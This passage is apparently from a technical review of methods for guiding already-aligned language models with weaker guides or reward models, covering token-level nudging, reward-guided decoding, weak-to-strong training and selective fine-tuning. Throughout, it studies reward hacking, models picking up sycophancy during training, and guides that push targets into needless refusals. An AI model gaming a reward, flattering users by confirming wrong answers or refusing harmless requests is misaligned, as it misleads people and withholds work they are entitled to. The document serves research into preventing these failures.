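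The handover rule would do little to protect an aligned target from a needless refusal by the guide. The rule depends on how predictable the draft is to the target, not on whether the target would have written it. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a model that would have answered the question can easily predict the next few words of a refusal. The target could therefore soon be confident enough to take over, and then finish the guide's refusal.

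### What would change with an aligned target

Alignment training changes the probabilities that these methods rely on. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that aligned models spread their probability over fewer possible continuations than untuned ones, and that a few words from Llama-3-8B-Instruct push the untuned Llama-3-70B towards the same pattern. An aligned target's confidence would probably fall below a threshold of 0.4 less often, so the guide would have fewer chances to interfere or to help.

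Fei and colleagues chose uncertainty as the trigger because, in an untuned target, it often marks a place where the aligned version would have written something else. In a target that is already aligned, uncertainty is more likely to mark a difficult step, where a weaker guide has little to offer, or a choice between equally good words, where guidance isn't needed.

The Python question from the first section shows how a free choice could lead to a refusal. There the target gave "To" a probability of 0.80, so with a threshold of 0.4 the software would not consult the guide and the target would answer. Now suppose the target is just as likely to answer, but its probability is split among several ways to begin. It gives "To" 0.35, "You" 0.30, "Use" 0.20 and "Sorry" 0.05. Its top probability is below the threshold, so the software consults the guide, which gives "Sorry" 0.70 and "To" 0.10.

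Nudging inserts "Sorry". BlendIn does too, because the blended probability is 0.49 for "Sorry" and only 0.18 for "To". The target had put at least 85% of its probability on words that begin an answer, but the rule depends only on the single most probable word. Adding up the probabilities of openings that lead to the same decision would avoid this error, though the software would need a way to group them.

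An aligned target can also be confidently wrong, and the guide does not intervene when the target is confident. One of Fei and colleagues' tests describes a coin that several people flip or leave alone, and asks which side faces up at the end. The aligned Gemma-2-27B scored 11.3%, because large aligned models tend to reply that the chance is 50%. The nudged untuned version scored 42.7%. If the aligned model is confident in its mistaken reply, even a guide that would have answered correctly could not correct it.

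*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* provides some direct evidence on tuned targets. It tested both untuned and instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, using a scoring model to adjust token probabilities only where the target was uncertain. Both kinds improved, but the tuned ones improved less. Steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens usually gave the best results, and steering more sometimes lowered the scores. In these tests the guide was the same size as the target, so it wasn't the weaker model by that measure. According to the paper, tokens the target is confident about can also have large effects later in the response.

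Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing a small guide with an aligned target. Their targets, listed in the appendix, were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. The Llama models were already aligned, but the earliest Mistral had little safety training. The tiny guide was not necessarily worse than any of them at judging safety. Unlike Nudging's rule, theirs uses the guide when the guide is relatively confident and the next word carries a lot of meaning, regardless of how confident the target is.

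On three safety tests, a judge model preferred the guided responses to the unguided ones for all five target models, by net margins of 3 to 22 percentage points. Helpfulness or harmlessness sometimes fell, but never by more than 4.1 points. Guiding the same proportion of tokens at random did worse by an average of 6 to 12 points, depending on the test, so the choice of tokens mattered. On general requests, however, Zhu and colleagues compared their method only with guidance at every token, so it is unclear whether the guide still made those responses worse than the target's unguided ones.

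## Reward models that steer a post-trained model

A reward model can steer a target token by token as well as choose among finished drafts. In one experiment with an already aligned target, token-by-token steering raised the average reward, but GPT-4 judged most of the responses to be worse.

### How reward-guided search works

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a simple version. For each new token, the software does the following:

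1. It takes the target's k most probable next tokens, for instance ten.
2. It adds each of these candidates to the text so far, and the reward model scores the result.
3. It combines the reward r with the target's own preference, using a guidance strength w:

s(v) = log P_target(v) + w · r(text so far, v)

4. It picks the candidate with the highest combined score, or samples according to the scores, and starts again.

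The guide can't introduce a token outside the target's top k, but the top k can easily include a token that begins a refusal. In the Python example from the first section, the target's logit for "To" is about 2.8 higher than its logit for "Sorry", so "Sorry" overtakes "To" if its advantage in reward, multiplied by the guidance strength w, exceeds 2.8. At w = 0.5, the reward model would have to score "Sorry" 5.5 points higher than "To", but at w = 2, a lead of 1.4 points is enough.

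The main target was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to imitate preferred responses from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it was partly aligned. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model, so it was no smaller than the target, and it identified the preferred response in 74.6% of validation pairs. Guidance at a strength of 1.5 raised the average reward by 19.6%. GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the unguided one for 64% of 300 prompts.

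Khanov and colleagues also used smaller reward models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, to steer OPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which had been through similar fine-tuning. The average reward rose in every pairing. However, all of these averages came from the 350-million-parameter reward model, so in half of the pairings the same model both guided the outputs and scored them.

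### Stronger guidance on Qwen3-8B

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS on Qwen3-8B in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They call the unguided model the "base model" and don't link to a checkpoint, but Qwen3-8B is the name of the aligned version. Its model card lists both pretraining and post-training, and Qwen publishes the model without post-training separately as Qwen3-8B-Base. One sample response also begins "Okay, so I need to help this user", which is typical of a model trained to reason before answering.

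The guide was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. It was the same size as the target, so it wasn't weaker by that measure, and the experiment didn't compare how well the two models judge responses. The results therefore show how an imperfect guide can affect an aligned target, but not how a smaller guide would.

The target answered 1,000 prompts at each of four strengths from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the responses with unguided ones. The results at 0.5 showed no sign of a problem. At higher strengths the average reward increased, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided response in more than 60% of comparisons. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a majority, so this is good evidence of interference, although it depends on a single AI judge.

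GPT-4's rating combined helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and several other qualities, so it is unclear which of them deteriorated. The paper's sample responses suggest that whether the model refuses a request can be a factor. When guided by the ordinary reward, the model explained how someone might misrepresent the context of an artifact, and described improper ways to dispose of electronic waste as things to avoid. It refused both requests when guided by the reshaped reward that Wang and colleagues recommend. They present the refusals as better aligned, but a teacher preparing a lesson on museum fraud might consider the refusal to discuss the artifact an over-refusal.

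### Over-steering and reward hacking

Guidance that is too strong can fail in two ways. In over-steering, it pushes the guided model so far from its usual predictions that the text becomes incoherent and the reward falls. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse, because the guided model produces text that the reward model scores too highly.

Khanov and colleagues observed over-steering as they increased w. The average reward rose and then fell, and at high values of w the responses became less related to the prompts. They suspect that a high w favors tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the response as a whole. Scoring unfinished text probably adds to the problem, because reward models learn from complete responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that their scores for fragments are less accurate and more variable.

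A developer can detect over-steering by raising the strength until the reward stops increasing. Khanov and colleagues chose their strength of 1.5 similarly, by looking for the highest average reward on a validation set. GPT-4's ratings suggest that this worked for their target. On Qwen3-8B, the same procedure would have selected a strength at which the responses had already become worse. To detect this kind of reward hacking, a developer needs a judge other than the guide.

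A second reward model may not be a reliable judge either. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank ten unguided Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and the Skywork model that guided Qwen3-8B disagreed on 40% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose the same best response for only 20% of prompts, compared with 10% by chance. UltraRM disagreed less with a Skywork model based on Llama, on 31% of pairs. The reward models may disagree partly because an aligned model's responses are close in quality.

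Over-steering can also begin at very low guidance strengths. Controlled Decoding trains a separate network to predict the finished response's reward from the target's internal state, which avoids having to score unfinished responses. When Wang and colleagues used it on the already aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Llama-based Skywork reward, even weak guidance noticeably lowered the average reward. With UltraRM as the reward model, the best gain was a negligible 0.06. ARGS raised the same target's average Skywork reward from −0.24 to 1.87, so the problem was probably the prediction network. That network was only a small addition to the target, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy.

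### What a cap on the reward does

On Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues also tried capping the reward for each candidate token at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the average reward, but at the higher guidance strengths GPT-4 preferred the capped outputs to the uncapped ones. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not occur even at those strengths.

When two tokens both score above the cap, the guide adds the same amount to each, so the choice between them depends only on the target. Unguided Qwen3-8B responses scored 2.76 on average in this setup, so a cap of 2 probably left many choices to the target.

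Capping the reward model's scores limits the effect of scores that are too high, but it doesn't help with scores that are too low. Suppose, in the Python example, that the reward model gives "To" a score of 3 and "Sorry" a score of 6, and that the strength is 2. Without a cap, the guide adds 6 more to "Sorry" than to "To", which outweighs the target's preference of 2.8 for "To". A cap of 5 reduces that difference to 4, and the target still refuses. A cap of 2 removes the difference, and the target answers. But if the reward model had scored "To" at 0, a cap of 2 would leave a difference of 4 and the target would refuse.

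Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards stay between 0 and B, the KL divergence between the guided and unguided distributions can't exceed w · T · B, where T is the maximum number of tokens. For a 128-token response with B and w both equal to 2, the limit is 512 nats. The limit for choosing the best of four drafts is only 1.4 nats, so the theorem allows almost any change to the response. It also assumes that rewards can't fall below zero, but the experiment capped rewards without setting that floor. The evidence that a tight cap helps therefore comes mostly from GPT-4's ratings rather than the proof.

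Capping can also remove useful guidance, because it erases the difference between a good response and an excellent one. In another test on Qwen3-8B, with questions from Reddit, a cap lowered the average reward under Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as with no guidance (2.95). Under ARGS, the average barely changed, from 3.26 to 3.29. The guiding reward model supplied all these scores, so they don't show whether the responses were better or worse.

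### When true quality rises and then falls

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formalize reward hacking for methods that choose among drafts in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They distinguish the proxy reward (the guide's score) from the true reward (the actual quality of the response).

Their definition assumes that raising a setting θ, such as the number of drafts, increases both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the unguided target. Reward hacking occurs if there is some value θ† beyond which the expected true reward is always lower than at θ†. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, where the developer should stop raising θ.

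For best-of-N sampling, they replace each draft's proxy reward with its percentile u among the target's possible responses. The best of n drafts then has the probability density n · u^(n−1), so the expected true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r_true(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the selected draft is more likely to come from the top of the guide's ranking. The effect on quality depends on whether higher-ranked drafts are better, both near the bottom of the ranking and near the top.

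| True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Effect of more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

In one example constructed by Khalaf and colleagues, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, where u is a draft's percentile in the guide's ranking, expressed as a fraction. The best drafts are around the 92nd percentile, and those at the very top are poor. When the guide picks its top-ranked draft, expected quality is 0.19 with one draft, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 with 80. The proxy reward rises throughout, because each extra draft is another chance to find a response that the guide overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse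 in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

They also present a proof that the expected true reward has at most one turning point. The result holds if true quality has a single peak along the guide's ranking, as in the example above, but not in general. Suppose drafts have a quality of 1 between the 75th and 85th percentiles of that ranking and between the 99.3rd and 99.7th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality then rises from 0.10 with one draft to 0.23 with five, falls to 0.11 with 25, and climbs to 0.30 with 200 before falling again. A search that assumes a single peak could stop at five drafts and miss the higher quality at 200.

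With an aligned target, the decline may begin sooner, because fewer of its drafts are bad enough for the guide to reject reliably.

### How HedgeTune picks a stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues use this account in HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates the hacking threshold:

1. The developer collects responses from the target, with the guide's score and a true score for each one.
2. The algorithm converts the guide's scores to percentiles.
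3. It calculates how the expected true reward changes as the setting increases, and looks for the point where the change is zero. For best-of-N, this is the value of n that satisfies

∫₀¹ r_true(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

4. It rounds n to the nearest whole number, and the developer uses that many drafts from then on.

The true scores have to come from a better judge, such as a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every request. HedgeTune therefore needs some independent information about quality, but only once.

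The algorithm can also tune soft best-of-N, which selects draft i with probability proportional to exp(λ · r_i). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the method is the same as ordinary best-of-N. A moderate λ lets a developer generate many drafts without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

In a synthetic test, the researchers used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the guide's ranking at the top of the scale. Even when only the top 5% was wrong, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more drafts. HedgeTune also found the peaks for best-of-N. The summaries came from a small Pythia model fine-tuned for summarization, not an aligned chat model, and the guide's errors were artificial.

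A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training, so it was at most partly aligned. The guides were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, which also supplied the true scores. The experiment didn't measure whether these much smaller guides were worse than the target at judging responses.

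With some guides, true reward rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased. This pattern was more noticeable when the guide had learned from fewer examples or when a quarter of its training labels were random errors. Soft best-of-N could reach the peak and stay close to it. With other guides, quality fell from the start, and no guidance worked best.

These tests concern choosing among drafts, so they don't show that HedgeTune would find the right strength for ARGS, which scores tokens. To use HedgeTune with an aligned target, a developer would need scores for that target's own responses, because the peak could be at a different strength for another model's responses. The chosen strength is based on an average over many prompts, so it can still be too high for a kind of request that the guide judges badly.

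### When the target is at fault

A limit on guidance can also preserve a target's faults. Wang and colleagues give an example of a model that has only two possible responses to a political question. Without guidance, it gives a slanted response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The example is invented, but they cite research in which users perceived most leading models as left-leaning.

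If the guide uses the user's true values as rewards at a strength of 1, the weights become 0.9 · e¹ and 0.1 · e². The slanted response still has a probability of 0.77, and the neutral one 0.23. The guide ranks the responses correctly, but its reward difference of 1 is smaller than the target's initial preference for the slanted response, which is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Exaggerated rewards of 0 for the slanted response and 3 for the neutral one change their probabilities to 0.31 and 0.69, which raises the average value to the user from 1.23 to 1.69. The stronger guidance is correct here, even though it moves the model further from its original behavior and overstates how much better the neutral response is.

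Wang and colleagues extend this to any number of responses. They prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best strategy is to give B to every response whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The best threshold equals the average value to the user of the guided model's responses with this strategy. In the political example, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two responses. In practice, the software estimates the threshold from ten samples or candidate tokens and makes the jump from 0 to B more gradual.

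They tested this reshaped reward with ARGS on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both already aligned, using guides about the same size as the targets. The responses had a higher average reward than those from ordinary ARGS in all four setups. GPT-4 rated them at least as good in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the setup. But these comparisons were with other guided responses, so they don't show whether the targets would have done better alone.

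The method assumes that the guide's reward reflects what the user values. Adding random noise to the reward barely changed the results, but random errors tend to cancel out. If a reward model consistently preferred refusals, every refusal that scored above the threshold would get the maximum reward, and exaggerating the reward would damage good behavior as effectively as it corrects a bias.

### Limiting strength when nobody knows which side is wrong

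The political example works equally well in reverse. Suppose the target gives a correct answer with a probability of 0.9, and a mistaken guide prefers the wrong one. The exaggerated reward would now make the wrong answer more likely, at 0.69. If the developer doesn't know which model is right, the chance of a correct answer depends on how often the guide is right when the two disagree:

| How often the guide is right | No guidance | Reward difference of 1 | Reward difference of 3 |
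|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 66% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 34% | 61% |

Moderate guidance is never the best choice in this two-answer case. It reduces the damage when the guide is usually wrong, but gives up much of the benefit when the guide is usually right. It can be best when there are many possible responses, because a guide may correctly score the bad ones low but misrank the rest. This pattern underlies reward hacking and explains why a cap or a well-chosen number of drafts can help.

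A limit also determines how strong a preference the guide can override. If rewards stay between 0 and 2 and the strength is 0.5, the guide can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. It then cannot reverse a 9-to-1 preference, whether it came from good safety training or from a political bias. Deciding which preferences the guide should be able to override requires evidence about which model is right on that kind of request. HedgeTune gets this evidence from an independent judge, but only as an average over the calibration prompts.

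## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

The guides in the previous sections act while the target is writing. The remaining option is to train the target on a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the best-known test of this at OpenAI, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones, to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

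The strong models in these experiments were untuned, not aligned assistants, so the results show how much a large model copies a small one's mistakes, but not whether weak labels undo earlier alignment.

### How the experiment worked

Burns and colleagues call the guide the "supervisor" and the target the "student". For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This model became the guide.
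2. The guide labeled the other half, making mistakes as it went.
3. They trained the target on these weak labels alone.
4. They trained another copy of the target on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (target with weak labels − guide) / (target with correct labels − guide)

A PGR of 0 means the target did no better than its guide, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if all the labels had been correct. In a side experiment on image recognition, the guide was AlexNet, an older network that scored 56.6%. A stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%.

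The PGR formula compares the trained target with its guide, but not with the target before training. This omission matters little if the target couldn't do the task beforehand, but an aligned target may already do it well. Suppose a guide scores 60% and an aligned target scores 85%. Training on the guide's labels lowers the target's score to 75%, while training on correct labels would have raised it to 90%. The PGR is a respectable 50%, even though training on the weak labels lowered the target's score by 10 points.

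### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

On 22 language tasks, such as deciding whether the answer to a science question is correct, the largest targets often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest guide and the largest target, the median share recovered was about 25%.

The results were much worse when Burns and colleagues trained the guide and target as reward models for chatbot responses, which was the most alignment-relevant task they tested. The targets usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when guide and target were fairly close in size. First training the target to predict the text of the responses, without any preference data, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

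The strong models had seen chess games in pretraining and could already suggest moves, so their performance on chess puzzles can be compared before and after training on a weaker model's labels. Some strong models trained on a much weaker model's labels got worse at the puzzles. This is interference, although the strong models were unaligned and the task had nothing to do with safety.

Such losses may also occur when the labels are correct. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. A guide that labels only what it understands could have a similar effect.

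### How targets copy mistakes

When the guide was much weaker than the target, the target's accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The target apparently learned the task first and then the guide's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

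The trained targets also agreed with their guides more often than the guides were right. If a guide is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the target agrees with it on 80%, correct answers can account for at most 70 points of that agreement. The other 10 points or more must come from the 30% of questions the guide got wrong, so the target has copied at least a third of the guide's mistakes.

Larger targets copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may find a small model's errors hard to learn from limited data. To test how much this difficulty matters, they made imitation trivial by adding the guide's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An aligned assistant might imitate a guide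 more readily than an untuned model because it has already learned a good deal about what people want to hear, but the experiments didn't test aligned assistants.

How much the target improves on its guide depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as their number. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the target was far more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. It barely improved on the guide when the guide's mistakes followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. A small safety model that refuses every question containing the word "kill" makes mistakes that follow such a pattern.

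Some of the target's knowledge survived training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read answers from the target's internal state. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original target and 78% on the target trained on weak labels. The trained target's own answers were noticeably less accurate than that, so copying the weak labels had evidently affected those answers more than the information behind them.

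### Letting the target disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the target for standing by its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_guide) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the label. For a yes-or-no question, f is the target's probability of "yes", f_guide is the guide's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding cutoff changes with each batch so that half of the examples count as "yes". The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest targets and 0.5 for the others.

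This is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α) · f_guide + α · f̂, where f̂ is the target's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the guide gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the target gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Ordinary training would use the label 0.9 and pull the target towards "yes". With α at 0.75, the label is 0.225, and the target can keep answering "no". Whenever α is above 0.5, the blended label is on the same side of 0.5 as the target's answer, however confident the guide is. The guide therefore has most of its influence early on, while the target is still learning the task.

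With the smallest guide and the largest target, the extra term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The targets copied fewer of the guide's mistakes, as intended. Smaller targets did slightly worse than with ordinary training. When the guide's opinion was part of the question, the PGR was still only 4.6%.

Rounding gives a low-confidence prediction the same weight as a high-confidence one, so the term preserves the target's guesses along with its knowledge. If an aligned target wrongly refuses a harmless question that the guide labels correctly, the term would help preserve the refusal. The term also relies on tasks having a few possible answers in known proportions, so it would need changes to protect free-form responses.

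### What misfit has to do with improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain mathematically how a target can do better than its labels. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained target's predictions and the guide's labels. Under the conditions below,

error of trained target ≤ error of guide − misfit

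where each error is the average squared difference from the truth. If the guide's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the target's error is at most 6.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Training selects the function closest to the guide's labels among those the target can learn. If those functions include the truth and form a convex set (one that contains every blend of its members), then the lines from the selected function to the truth and to the guide's labels meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance between the guide's labels and the truth is therefore at least the sum of the selected function's squared distances from each.

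The misfit is the part of the labels that the target failed to learn, and under these conditions it is all error. The target still learns the errors it can represent, so if it can reproduce the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and it learns every mistake. This is consistent with the finding that random mistakes did little harm and easily imitated ones did a lot.

The result applies only when the task is to predict a number, the loss is squared error, and the target has enough data to find the best fit. The functions the target can learn must also form a convex set, which they do if only its last linear layer is trained, but generally don't if the whole network is. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with KL divergence as the measure of misfit. Its guarantee applies to a blend of several output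 layers trained to minimize the divergence in the opposite direction from usual, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning either.

Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality by having eight small networks label molecules for a larger one. The larger network's error was always above the limit the inequality would set if its conditions held exactly. In the best case, the error was 1.07 and the limit was 0.90. But the small network with the lowest limit also produced the lowest error in the larger network, so the calculation was useful for choosing between small networks.

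The misfit measures how much the two models still disagree after training, not which one is right, so a large misfit can accompany a loss of accuracy. When Charikar and colleagues had the more capable network supply the labels, the misfit matched the amount of accuracy lost. The same thing happened when the larger network had too little pretraining data and had learned less useful features than the smaller one.

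Like the PGR, the guarantee doesn't account for the target's error before training. If an aligned target starts with an error of 3, the guide's error is 10, and the misfit is 4, training could double the target's error to 6 without violating the inequality.

### When the guide labels unfamiliar data

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the guide labeled the same kind of data that it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the guide labels a different kind. They trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs as the guide, then had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the target trained on these labels was less accurate than its guide.

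They also propose a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several guides and learns how much to trust each one:

1. The target first trains on examples that all the guides label the same way, with equal weight for each guide.
2. The software then adjusts the weights so that the combined labels fit the target's predictions more closely.
3. It trains the target on the newly weighted labels, and repeats steps 2 and 3.

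The target's own predictions help determine which guide it learns from. The most accurate guide usually got the largest weight, even though the software had no correct labels. The first step could backfire if the guides share a mistake, because they would then agree on the wrong label.

The table shows results with one guide and with RAVEN, which used three guides. The first three tests, unlike the fourth, involved unfamiliar data. In the last test, the guide had learned which responses people find helpful and then had to judge which were harmless.

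| Score (%) | Guide alone | Target, one guide | Target, RAVEN | Target, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Wildlife photographs | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Medical images | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Harmlessness, win rate | 59.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

With one guide, the target recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary photographs but very little on the unfamiliar images. On the satellite images it scored half a point below its guide. RAVEN helped in every row, but on unfamiliar images the target remained far below what it could achieve with correct labels.

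The image targets were vision models that had learned general features without labels. They had no safety training and couldn't classify the images until they were trained to, so they had no earlier accuracy that could fall. These results therefore show that a target can do worse than its guide, but not that it can do worse than it did before.

The harmlessness test is closer to the case of an already aligned target. A half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged pairs of responses, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from its preferences, and GPT-4o rated the larger model's responses. The shift from helpfulness to harmlessness did no obvious damage. The larger model beat the smaller one by 1.6 points, about the same margin as when the smaller model had learned from harmlessness data, though the shifted test used three times as many training examples. It is unclear whether the larger model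 was already aligned, and the comparison doesn't include its score before training, so the result doesn't show whether the weak preferences improved its behavior or made it worse.

### Misleading patterns in the labels

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a more specific kind of shift, which involves spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually predicts the right label without being the reason for it. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. The mistake shows up in the minority of pictures where the background doesn't match the bird.

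Liu and colleagues analyzed how the outcome depends on the share of minority examples in the guide's training data, in the data it labels, and in the final test. In the simplest case, the two models represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways. The error that the correlation causes is then proportional to

- (share in test − share in guide's data)² for the guide
- (share in target's data − share in guide's data)² for the target

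Suppose minority examples make up 40% of the guide's data, 10% of the target's and 50% of the test. The squared difference is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the guide and (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for the target, so the target's error from this source is nine times the guide's. If the misleading feature is strong enough, the target does worse than its guide, and adding more weak labels doesn't fix this.

They then tested ten pairs of vision models on up to four image datasets, training only the final layer of each model. On average, the strong model's advantage over the weak model shrank as their training data became less alike, even when the strong model's data were better balanced. When the weak model had learned from biased images, the strong model gained more from images with the same bias than from an even mix. Retraining the strong models on the examples they were most confident about, a form of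 label filtering, improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

These targets were not aligned language models, but safety labels could plausibly have the same weakness. For example, a guide may learn when to refuse from data in which nearly every question containing "kill" is harmful. If it then labels questions from programmers, harmless uses of the word are much more common, and the guide's mistakes on them make up a much larger share of the labels the target learns from.

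### Why an accurate guide can be the wrong choice

One might respond to these results by choosing the most accurate guide available. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can fail, because the target may ignore one guide's mistakes and copy another's. For the simplest kind of learner they consider, the target's error after training is

error of trained target = error with correct labels + copied part of the guide's error

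Charikar and colleagues' main result guarantees that the target will be at least as good as its guide because it assumes that the target would have no error if trained on correct labels. Without that assumption, the target improves on the guide only if the part of the guide's error that it doesn't copy is larger than the error it would have made with correct labels.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the guides have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the target's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The situations differ only in whether the target can represent the larger part of the guides' error. These figures fit a guide error made up of parts of 4 and 1, and a target that would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The target's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it copies only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it copies only the larger part.

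Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't always show whether the trained target has lower error than the guide. They construct two situations in which the guide gives the same labels and the target learns the same function, but the correct labels differ. The target's error is 3 lower than the guide's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Telling the two apart requires some correct labels or outside knowledge of how the guide makes its mistakes.

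In a simulation, the rank correlation between a guide's accuracy and its value to the target was 0.34 when errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match. The theory covers linear learners with squared loss, and all the experiments use synthetic data, so it is unknown how often a more accurate guide is a worse choice in practice. A developer can still avoid this problem by training a small trial version of the target with each guide and testing each version on a few correctly labeled examples.

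### Losing alignment through later training

Further training can damage an aligned model even when no weaker model is involved. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested ways to teach a model something new without losing its earlier alignment. They assumed that the developer has less than a quarter as much alignment data as new training data, and that the alignment data doesn't cover every situation where the model might go wrong.

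Azarbal and colleagues' first target was Qwen3-8B, which was already aligned. Before the new training, none of its answers scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment. They trained it on harmful medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and wanted to confine the bad behavior to medicine. This behavior stood in for any that a developer wants in only one setting.

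Adding about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to the training data slightly reduced the model's general alignment instead of protecting it. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the new behavior.

Applying a KL penalty to the same examples worked better. Like the penalty in ordinary preference tuning, it discourages the model from straying from its original predictions, but it applies only to the alignment examples, so the model can still change on the new task. This method and one based on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best combinations of alignment and new learning. Neither removed the trade-off between the two, and a heavier KL penalty preserved more alignment but meant the model learned somewhat less.

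The second experiment is more relevant to weak labels because every label was correct. Azarbal and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The answer was always right, so the model always agreed.

Gemma became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic. It began to confirm wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it gave the right answer to the same question asked plainly. The training clearly interfered with something the target knew, even though the labels contained no errors. A guide's labels could similarly teach something unintended. For instance, if they were mostly justified refusals, the target might learn to refuse in general.

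To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment examples worked best. The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Only alignment examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy about common divisors.

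A simplified experiment shows how quickly a narrow change can spread. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to answer with a color that depended on a trigger word and a point's position, and the model reached 100% accuracy. When they then reversed the colors for words expressing positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored the right answer for that word but for few others, while adding five words restored accuracy more widely.

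Like the limits on guidance in the previous section, a KL penalty can preserve a target's faults. For instance, if the alignment examples include questions that the target needlessly refuses, the penalty can preserve those refusals.

### The missing experiment

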